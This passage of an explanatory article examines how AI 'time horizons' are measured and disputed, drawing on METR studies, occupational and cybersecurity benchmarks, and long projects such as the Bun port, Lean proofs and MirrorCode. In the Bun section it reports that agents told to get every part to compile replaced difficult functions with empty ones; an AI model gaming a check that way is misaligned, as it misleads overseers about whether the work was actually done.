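Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits the curve to the runs on all tasks without estimating the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, so the hard tasks already pull the curve down. Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's figure typical, but still doubted that the figure was properly marginal.

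METR's Alexander Barry agreed that the marginal definition is the right one. But Barry's own model, which also used it, gave recent AIs 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times are only expert guesses. If someone lists a one-hour task at five hours, it will look surprisingly easy for its length, and Moss's model will count the error as a real difference in difficulty. Barry calculated horizons only from tasks with measured times. Moss accepted that this could explain the gap.

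METR found that an extra term in its calculation had mistakenly made every curve too flat. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Soon afterwards, in March 2026, Barry published METR's note on whether other modelling choices mattered as much. Some of the note's alternative curves allow for more failures on very easy tasks, for instance by capping the chance of success at 99.5%. Others assume no particular shape and follow the average results of tasks of similar length.

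None of the reasonable alternatives supported a tenfold cut, and most raised recent models' 80% horizons. The methods that assume no shape for the curve are the best test of Moss's claim, because they estimate success on a random task of a given length without a theory of difficulty. One of them put Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at just over an hour, about the same as METR's curve. Moss's model had put the 80% horizon of the best AIs from a few months earlier at about six minutes. Models don't improve tenfold in a few months, so METR's 80% horizons are probably much more accurate than Moss's marginal ones, at least on METR's own tasks.

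Barry was more worried about errors in the human times. In any noisy set of measurements, the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than listed. To estimate the effect, Barry added more random errors to the times, watched how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no errors. This cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80% horizon slightly, to 1 hour 16 minutes. Three other curves gave similar results after the same correction, with 50% horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. If the correction is right, the 80% horizon is five to six times shorter than the 50% one, instead of ten times. But the correction is very uncertain, and Barry couldn't rule out any reduction in the 50% horizon between zero and 60%.

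Moss and Barry therefore disagree about whether METR's 80% horizons are too long or too short. They agree that people should care about success on a random task, and that tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty. The dispute affects forecasts less than it affects estimates of what current models can do. In Moss's model, AI reaches a one-month 80% horizon 11 to 20 months later under the marginal definition than under the typical one, depending on the assumed trend.

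### When a 50% horizon is useful

Whether a 50% chance of success is worth having depends largely on the cost of checking. Suppose a job takes a person time $W$, and checking an AI's attempt takes time $c$. If the attempt fails, the person does the job themselves. With a success rate of $p$, the expected time is $c + (1-p)W$, which is less than $W$ whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{W}$$

When Kwa and colleagues tested models on issues from METR's own code, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade an attempt. At that rate, an AI saves time on a 20-minute issue if it succeeds more than 17.5% of the time. On a five-minute issue it has to succeed more than 70% of the time, so an AI with an even chance would waste the maintainer's time. (This leaves out the time spent writing instructions and the cost of running the AI.)

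If a program can check the output, $c$ is close to zero and the AI is worth using at almost any success rate. A mathematician who wants a proof in a formal language can run an AI several times and keep any proof that passes the check. Failed attempts use only computing time, so it makes sense to try problems well beyond the AI's 50% horizon.

A 50% horizon is misleading when checking takes nearly as long as the work. If an AI reviews some software and reports no security flaws, someone may have to repeat the review to be sure. Then $c$ is almost as large as $W$, and the AI saves time only if it is nearly always right.

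A 50% time horizon is even more misleading when people can't catch failures before they do damage. Suppose each success saves an amount $W$ and each unnoticed failure costs an amount $L$. Using the AI without checking its work saves money only if its success rate $p$ is above $L/(W+L)$. If a payroll mistake costs a company 49 times as much as the labour saved, the AI has to succeed more than 98% of the time. GPT-5's curve reaches that rate only for tasks of about a minute.

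An employer with a recurring job can run the AI on it twenty times and check every result instead of relying on the horizon. Because models are fairly consistent, this may reveal jobs that the AI can do almost every time, even some as long as its 50% horizon. An employer can't identify these jobs from the horizon alone, and can't run this test on a one-off job before deciding whether to trust the result.

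## Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

The success curve slopes down because AI systems fail more often at tasks that take people longer. If they failed equally often at every length, the curve would be flat and there would be no time horizon to measure. But task length here is the time a person needs, and people can be slow for reasons that don't affect an AI.

### Why a task can take a long time

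Some tasks are long because there is a lot to do. Renaming 2,000 files by hand takes a person most of a day, but an AI can write a program that does it in seconds. Other tasks are long because the worker has to look things up. A programmer who is new to a software library may spend an afternoon reading its documentation, which a language model has probably read in training. The model loses that advantage when the information isn't public, as with the reason for an odd workaround in a company's code. Waiting can also make a task longer without making it harder, as when a program takes 40 minutes to compile.

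Tasks that need care are more likely to trouble an AI. A lawyer checks a long contract slowly because one missed clause could spoil the job. An AI reads faster, but a longer contract also gives it more clauses to miss. Debugging should be harder still. METR's typical example of a task that takes several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

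A task can also take people a long time because it needs an idea. They may think about a problem for hours and then write down the solution in a minute. Those hours are a poor predictor of how hard the task is for an AI, which may have the idea immediately or never.

Two hypothetical tasks each take a person an hour. In the first, a clerk has to copy 600 figures from scanned invoices into a spreadsheet without any errors. In the second, a student has to work out whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. After an hour, the student notices that they can't, because each domino covers one black square and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour.

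Suppose a clerk takes one hour to copy 600 figures and two hours to copy 1,200. An AI that miscopies one figure in 10,000 has a 94% chance of copying all 600 correctly and an 89% chance of copying all 1,200 correctly. For an AI that miscopies one in 1,000, the chance drops from 55% to 30%. The longer task is therefore harder for both AIs, but the difference is larger for the less accurate one.

The domino puzzle is famous, so an AI has probably read the solution and can answer at once. The same AI might fail every time on a new puzzle that also takes students an hour. A bigger board would not make the domino puzzle harder for anyone who sees the trick.

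METR's method would list both tasks at one hour and predict the same success rate for each. These predictions can still be right on average if the long tasks in a suite usually need more care and debugging than the short ones, but whether they do depends on who chose the tasks. One point in the discussion of *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* is that task length mixes repetition and the number of subtasks with "intrinsic difficulty", and that METR could make new long tasks as easy or as hard as it wanted. Researchers therefore have to check the link between human time and AI failure separately for each suite.

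### The link in METR's software tasks

In METR's original suite, task length and difficulty for AI are strongly linked. Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their models on each task and found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in these averages ($R^2 \approx 0.8$). The models also tended to fail at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between them, so it makes sense to call one task harder than another for AIs in general.

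The very wide range of task lengths makes a high $R^2$ easier to get. It would be surprising if models did worse at picking a shell script out of four file names than at writing custom code for a graphics processor. Success rates also change abruptly at about one minute, where the suite switches from single-step questions to tasks that an agent carries out. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the difference between these two collections of tasks.

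Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty without using human time, then compared the estimates with METR's human completion times for its 170 tasks. The $R^2$ was 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

Liu and colleagues then used this relation to predict human times for other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of problems from hacking contests, 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the time people had needed, but the $R^2$ was only 0.45. They left out problems that no model solved, because they couldn't reliably estimate how difficult those were. The link was also looser in a larger mixture of 1,676 tasks, for which *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.42 between human times and the times predicted from AI difficulty.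 Human time is a better guide to AI difficulty in METR's suite than in many other collections.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Even in METR's suite, human time is a much better guide at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian showed this in October 2026 with data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. In their main model, AI $j$ has an ability $\alpha_j$ and task $i$ has a difficulty $\theta_i$. The chance $p_{ij}$ that the AI completes the task depends on the gap between them:

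$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta\,\theta_i$$

The constant $\beta$ is the same for every AI. A task's difficulty has one part that depends on its human time $T_i$, plus deviations for its family and for the task itself:

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \text{family deviation} + \text{task deviation}$$

The function $f$ converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes that $f$ is a straight line in the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a spline, a flexible curve, and required only that difficulty never decrease as human time increases.

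The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. On average, a 30-minute task in METR's suite is only slightly harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. To exaggerate the effect, suppose that difficulty rises by one point with every doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it doesn't rise at all. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes then doesn't have to handle harder tasks. Growing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also a tenfold increase, requires handling tasks that are 3.3 points harder. The real curve isn't completely flat, so the first increase is a gain, but a much smaller one than the second.

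This may be partly because baseliners spent time reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer. Many tasks in the flat stretch may differ mainly in how long people took to get started, which should matter little to an AI.

To check that the bend wasn't an accident of the data, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a curve fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and both of their models had better point estimates than the straight line on all 12. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these AIs' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the straight line and the bent curves gave nearly the same success rates, so the flat stretch affects the earlier part of the trend much more than the estimates for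 recent models.

### Predictiveness and comparability

Nguyen and Fithian propose two tests for any such measure. One is *predictiveness*, or how well human time predicts AI success. Suppose one AI has a horizon of 4 minutes and another has a horizon of 15 minutes. If the second does only slightly better than the first on tasks of either length, calling the difference a large increase in capability is misleading. To test predictiveness, they compare the slope of the fitted curve with that of a reference line on which human time would account for half of the variation in difficulty. METR's suite passes comfortably overall but does badly on tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long.

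*Comparability* asks whether multiplying the horizon by the same amount means the same thing everywhere on the scale. For each AI, they plot the chance of success at seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The lines for 4 minutes and 15 minutes run close together. An AI with a 15-minute horizon is only a little better than one with a 4-minute horizon at *all seven* lengths, while similar jumps elsewhere on the scale bring much larger improvements. (Equal steps in difficulty may still not be equal gains in usefulness, which is a separate question.)

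These tests can show that a horizon is misleading, but not that it measures the right thing. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real software work and that the human times are sound.

### Can the chart do without human time?

Their model also gives each AI's ability $\alpha$ directly, with no need to convert it into minutes. To compare these abilities with METR's horizons, Nguyen and Fithian rescaled them with two constants, $u$ and $v$:

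$$\log_2 h = u + v\,\alpha$$

With the best choice of $u$ and $v$, the rescaled abilities almost reproduced METR's chart ($R^2 = 0.996$). They were closer to METR's figures than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons.

This happens because an AI's ability is estimated from its results across the whole suite, and the flat stretch is a small part of it. METR's straight line is wrong between 2 and 30 minutes but close enough overall to place the AIs correctly. For an AI with a listed horizon of 10 minutes, METR's figure is therefore a good measure of ability but may be a poor estimate of the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. A simpler score may be enough to recover the trend. *How to game the METR plot* argued in December 2025 that a model's plain percentage on HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, already predicts the trend.

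Ranking models therefore doesn't require human times, and checking whether progress has been steady doesn't either, since a straight line of ability against release date stays straight however one rescales it. But abilities have no natural unit, so without human times to fix $v$, the same line could represent a doubling every month or every ten years. Predictions about what work people can delegate also depend on human times, because nobody could turn a score into hours without $u$.

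The match isn't completely independent of those times, because Nguyen and Fithian used them to help estimate the difficulties. Liu and colleagues estimated difficulty without human times and used METR's times only to convert it into hours. They found that horizons doubled about every six months, close to METR's result. Neither finding guarantees that the pattern will continue. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the curve could turn flat or steep again beyond 30 hours, where METR's suite has no tasks.

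### Contests, videos and computer use

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Where scores were available for easier and harder groups of tasks, METR estimated the slope $b$ of the success curve. It rejected a benchmark if $b$ was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.28. On METR's own tasks, $b$ averaged about 0.6, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8. METR had to assume this value for benchmarks with only an overall score, so those results can't show whether length matters.

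The link between task length and difficulty for AI was strong for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and for Mock AIME, a practice version of an American mathematics competition. But the human times for both were guesses that partly reflected difficulty, so it isn't surprising that they predict which questions AIs get wrong. For LiveCodeBench, Thomas Kwa assigned 8, 20 or 40 minutes to problems labelled easy, medium or hard. For Mock AIME, Kwa estimated how long contestants should spend on each question, then lengthened the times for questions that few contestants would get right.

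Success rates also fell much more steeply with task length on LiveCodeBench than on METR's own tasks. The slopes would match if LiveCodeBench's hard problems took about 40 times as long as its easy ones, but they take only five times as long. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways that have little to do with length. This is plausible, because contest problems often need a clever idea, as the domino puzzle does.

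For questions about videos, video length showed almost no link to difficulty. On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos of under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If this trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a person would need to answer, since a person can skip through the video.

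METR tried to exclude irrelevant footage by using CG-Bench, a benchmark whose annotators marked the parts of each video needed for the answer. Across 3,000 questions, doubling the length of the relevant parts lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero. METR thinks this is because a longer video doesn't add steps to the question. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also had no significant relation to what clients had paid for each job.

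The horizons in that study are now out of date, but they differed greatly between kinds of task. In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software was improving more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months. A single horizon for "AI" would therefore have been wrong by a large factor for many kinds of work. METR expected horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

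AI models have since become much better at using computers. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, where the typical task takes a person about two minutes. The new benchmark has 108 tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them, the best result in the June 2026 tests.

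Longer tasks were still harder. The better models completed 20% to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes and none longer than 163 minutes. But short tasks were often hard too. XLANG Lab called a task hard for AI if five models averaged less than 30% of the available points, and easy if they averaged more than 70%.

| Estimated human time | Share of tasks hard for AI |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44% |
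| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57% |
| Over 2 hours | 76% |

Only 11% of the tasks under 30 minutes were easy for the models. In one booking task, a pop-up window kept moving across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the window has moved by the time it clicks. An AI could fail in this way even on a job that takes a person seconds, because the difficulty is unrelated to the task's length.

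### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

The largest study of the question, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, April 2026, revised July 2026), found that length mattered much less than it does in METR's suite. It took tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation, and kept those on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information. The study then had 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answer each example in no more than 700 words.

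People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AIs had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person. The study covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings, and the answers were acceptable 60% of the time.

A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27. For a model with a 60% success rate, that means a fall to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues did the same calculation with METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08, which would take a model from 60% to about 34%. The slope also varied between job families:

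| Job family | Acceptable answers | Change in log-odds for a task ten times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | −0.39 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | −0.34 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | −0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | −0.28 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | −0.18 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | −0.14 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | −0.06 (not significant) |
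| Legal | 49.8% | +0.07 (not significant) |

In half of the 22 job families, Mertens and colleagues couldn't distinguish the slope from zero. They call the overall pattern a "rising tide", in which new models get somewhat better at tasks of every length. METR's steeper curve would mean "crashing waves", in which models quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always completing them.

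Mertens and colleagues think the most important reason for the gap may be that METR's tasks have definite right answers, while theirs are open-ended and draw on a wider range of skills. Several other possible explanations don't work well. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds, which nearly every recent model can do, but leaving out the shortest ones only reduces METR's slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the raters' time estimates would flatten the Mertens curve, but to explain the whole difference, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. Even when fitted separately to each model, the Mertens curves were much flatter than METR's.

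The subject of the work can't be the whole explanation, since computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of only −0.29. The format of the test probably matters a lot. If a task takes a worker a week, much of that time may go to finding information, waiting for colleagues and correcting earlier mistakes. Mertens and colleagues supplied the information and asked for a single written answer of at most 700 words, which removes most of this. They acknowledge that their design leaves out work with files, software and repeated exchanges with other people. Their result is good evidence that length matters little for self-contained writing tasks, but much weaker evidence about jobs that an agent has to carry out over many steps.

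### Why flat curves give short doubling times

Slow progress can look extremely fast when measured by time horizon if success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues found that the best models completed 60% of 1.5-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The same data imply that the time horizon doubled every 2.7 months.

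To see why, let $s$ be the fall in log-odds for a task ten times longer, and let $g$ be a new model's gain in log-odds at every length. The length at which the model reaches any fixed success rate then grows by a factor of

$$10^{\,g/s}$$

Going from 60% to 70% is a gain of 0.44 in log-odds. With $s = 0.27$, the length of tasks that the model completes 60% of the time grows 43-fold, from 1.5 hours to 65 hours. With METR's slope of 1.08, the same gain increases the length only 2.6-fold, to just under four hours. Over 15 months, the same improvement therefore gives a doubling time of about 2.8 months with the first slope and 11 months with the second.

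On a completely flat curve, the slightest improvement would make the horizon infinitely long. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in success rate. METR similarly suggests reporting a plain percentage score when longer tasks aren't harder for models. For an employer, "about 70% of answers are acceptable, whatever the length" is more useful than a horizon of 65 hours, especially since the 80% horizon in this study never exceeded about five minutes.

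### Horizons in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is closer to METR's own subject, and its horizons have grown at a similar pace. Peters (2025) made an early estimate in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, using five benchmarks with tasks of half a second to 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every five months. Models have since passed that level. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) listed limitations, including that the models had only one attempt at each task.

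The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a larger 2026 study by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. Horizons doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. The runs behind these horizons had a budget of two million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. With a larger budget, the estimate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

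The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a stricter 80% success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any single model kept the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI warns that human time is an inexact guide to difficulty for AIs, because they struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

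AISI limits each run to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. This limit probably makes longer tasks look harder than they are, because an agent usually needs more tokens for them and may run out before finishing. Cost isn't the reason for the limit, since runs in separate AISI tests with up to 50 million tokens cost an average of around $10 each.

Without the limit, success rates on AISI's suite are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. For these models, longer tasks in the suite were barely harder than shorter ones. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the results don't show at what length, if any, the models would begin to fail.

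## Long tasks that split into short ones

One person would need about six months to solve a thousand mathematics problems that take an hour each. METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of an AI, could each take one problem and finish within the hour. It treats a search for a few facts in ten million words of text the same way. METR wants its test tasks to be coherent units of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces.

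### Total work and the longest dependent chain

The *total work* in a job is the sum of the hours all its steps take. The *longest dependent chain* is the length, in hours, of the longest series of steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before. The thousand problems contain 1,000 hours of total work, but their longest chain is one hour. If someone debugs a system with 20 faults, and each one-hour repair reveals the next fault, both figures are 20 hours.

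The difference determines how much extra workers can help. If a job has total work $W$ and a longest chain $L$, then $n$ equally skilled people need a time $T$ of at least

$$T \ge \max\left(\frac{W}{n},\, L\right)$$

Ten people could solve the thousand problems in 100 hours, but they couldn't finish the debugging any sooner than one person could.

A baseliner works alone and has to do every piece in turn, so human time measures total work. A time horizon is meant to track something closer to the longest chain of dependent steps. METR describes it in terms of serial labour, and there would be no reason to exclude tasks that split into short ones if only the total hours mattered. David Rein, a co-author of METR's original paper, said in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP that METR wants to factor out expertise and measure something like the number of actions a task requires. The actions in a long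 task must also depend on one another, since a thousand separate problems would also require many actions.

Some tasks in the suite don't fit this description. Rein's example uses a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short code. The worker has to find two inputs that produce the same code, which Rein says depends more on knowing the right attack than on carrying out a long series of actions.

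Whether a task splits "trivially" is often unclear. The figures in this table are invented, but the proportions are plausible:

| Job | Total work | Longest chain | What the chain consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a novel | 320 hours | 48 hours | Agreeing on names and style, translating one chapter, reading the whole book through |
| Porting a program to another language | 2,000 hours | 120 hours | Writing rules for the port, porting one file, getting the parts to work together |
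| Writing a novel | 1,000 hours | 800 hours | Most of the chapters, in order |
| Debugging, where each repair reveals the next fault | 40 hours | 40 hours | Everything |

Forty translators could each take one chapter of a novel, but their chapters would be inconsistent unless someone first decided what to call the characters. It is unclear whether METR's rule admits such a job. Listing it at 320 hours gives an AI too much credit, while listing it at the eight hours needed for one chapter leaves out the planning and the final reading. The fairest figure would be about 48 hours, but timing a baseliner would not produce it.

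The novel is harder to classify because whether it splits into short tasks depends on how good it has to be. Several people can each write part of a formulaic thriller from a detailed outline. In a more ambitious book, what the author discovers about a character in chapter 3 may change chapter 20. A job's longest chain of dependent steps can therefore vary. An outline, a glossary or a set of porting rules shortens it by deciding in advance what each piece needs from the others.

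### The arithmetic of splitting

A job with many pieces looks almost impossible for an AI that sometimes fails. If the AI completes each one-hour piece 90% of the time, its chance of completing a hundred independent pieces without a failure is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. But if a check reveals which pieces are wrong, the AI can redo just those. With $n$ pieces, a success rate of $p$ and up to $k$ independent tries at each piece, the chance of getting all of them right is

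$$\left(1-(1-p)^k\right)^n$$

Allowing up to five tries per piece raises the chance of completing the whole task from 0.003% to 99.9%. This adds little work, because the AI completes most pieces on the first try and needs only about 111 attempts in total.

| Conditions, for 100 pieces at 90% each | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| One try at each | 0.003% |
| Up to two tries, perfect check | 37% |
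| Up to three tries, perfect check | 90% |
| Up to five tries, perfect check | 99.9% |
| Up to five tries, but the check passes one wrong result in ten | 33% |
| Up to five tries, perfect check, but the AI can never do 2% of such pieces | 13% |

The 99.9% figure assumes that a check catches every wrong piece and that each new try is independent of the earlier ones. Without a check, extra tries are useless because nobody knows which pieces to redo. Even a fairly good check that misses one in ten wrong results lets errors accumulate. About 1% of the accepted pieces are then wrong, so a hundred pieces will usually include at least one error.

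Repeated attempts also probably aren't independent. Models tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks, so a few pieces may never get done. How much this matters depends on the job. A person can translate the last few chapters of a book, but a proof with missing steps doesn't establish its result. Someone may also be able to split a piece the AI keeps failing at into smaller ones it can do.

Under good conditions, an AI that is fairly reliable on one-hour tasks can complete a 100-hour job that splits into such tasks. If a task suite listed that job at 100 hours, the AI's success would make its time horizon look much longer than it is.

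### The Bun port

Several projects of 2026 would have taken people months or years. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. In May, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude agents to rewrite it in another language, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.)

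Sumner decided to have agents translate the old program into Rust file by file, with as few changes as possible. Sumner spent three hours with Claude on a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust, and agents worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time worked through all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for errors, and another made corrections.

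None of this code worked at first. The compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, found about 16,000 errors, and Sumner's workflow divided these among the agents. The agents then worked through the tests that still failed. Bun's tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without changes, and they make more than a million checks. The rewritten program passed all of them before Sumner adopted it. The port still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

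Sumner also spent most of the 11 days monitoring and correcting the process. Early on, agents overwrote one another's work. Later, when Sumner asked them to get every part to compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner dealt with such problems by changing the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

Three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year, or roughly four hours for each of Bun's files, including the time to make the files work together. Tasks of that size are well within the horizons of recent models. The port is strong evidence that one engineer with AI agents can complete several person-years of work, but an AI with a horizon of about a day could have done most of the pieces.

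### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematical proofs can split even more cleanly when written in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. An agent can use a statement before anyone has proved it, so once the statements are settled, agents can prove them in any order, even if they form a long logical chain.

By September 2026, Claude agents had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents took 11 days to finish a job that people had expected to take years. The agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them. Mathematicians had already found the proof and its main steps, and the agents supplied the thousands of smaller statements that the proof checker Lean requires. DAPLab (2026),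 a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the project's software, describes how the software arranges the statements in a single tree. The software tracks which theorems depend on which, so that people and agents can work on different parts at once.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project. Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, and the proof that mathematicians have a complete list of them runs to about 15,000 pages, written by about 100 people. Staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents that rewrote the proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The staff supplied a plan that divided the work into 108 milestones, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩*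 (2026), reports a further division into about 380 smaller tasks.

Axiom found 34 places where the formal proof had to depart significantly from the published one. In the most serious case, a published argument for a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem relied on a false claim. The project avoided the problem by proving a new theorem with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification. The old proof didn't contain this theorem, so dividing that proof into smaller tasks could not have produced it.

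Lean checks almost perfectly whether a proof is valid, but it doesn't check whether a statement means what the original mathematician intended. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AI to formalise parts of the same classification in *FormaTheoria*. In a small trial, the AI translated only six out of ten items correctly without review. Such errors matter little for Fermat's Last Theorem, since anyone can read the final statement, and a wrong definition along the way can't make Lean accept a false proof of it. People have to check more of the classification by hand because its final statement relies on the definitions of many complicated groups.

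FormaTheoria also offers a rare measurement of a dependent chain. Its proof of one major theorem rests on 30,298 definitions and statements, the longest chain of which has 458 links, according to 韩 (Han, 2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. If every item took the same time, the chain would contain 1.5% of the total work, and with enough agents the project could run 66 times faster than with one. In Nie and colleagues' test on selected parts, running independent pieces in parallel made proof construction 4.2 times faster. Slow pieces that delay others, or a limit on how many agents run at once, could account for much of the difference.

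All these proofs took a huge amount of work, but most of it consisted of steps that Lean could check separately, and mathematicians had already worked out the overall argument. The proofs are therefore poor evidence that an AI could spend years developing a new proof in which each idea depended on the last.

### MirrorCode

The MirrorCode benchmark leaves more of the splitting to the AI. Epoch AI developed it with METR to find the largest software project an AI can complete on its own. An agent has to recreate an existing program without seeing its code, but it can run the original, read the documentation and look at examples of correct output. Epoch AI points out that the agent has to devise a structure for the whole program, which it wouldn't need to do to translate existing code piece by piece.

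The agent can run the visible tests any number of times. About a third of the tests are hidden, so that an agent can't succeed by storing the expected answers. To solve a task, the agent's program must give exactly the right output on every visible and hidden test. The current leaderboard allows up to seven days and 10 billion tokens for each attempt, about 4,000 times the token limit in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

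Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, just short of the threshold for success.

When the benchmark came out in mid-2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes more detailed results. Seventeen of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. Opus 4.7 recreated pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. The models did worst on ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code.

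MirrorCode is better evidence of a long horizon than the Bun port or the proofs, because a single agent planned the program, wrote it and made the parts fit together. But the work still splits to some extent, since an agent can build many of gotree's commands one at a time and use the visible tests to find which ones are still wrong. The existing program is also a more exact specification than most employers can give. The human times are estimates, and the longest for gotree is more than eight times the shortest.

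The models had probably also seen some of the original programs in training. Epoch AI doubts that this explains the results, because models recreated several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had memorised. MirrorCode supports a horizon of weeks for recreating software whose behaviour is fixed, but it is much weaker evidence about projects where the team has to decide what the software should do.

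### Could horizons jump once they reach weeks?

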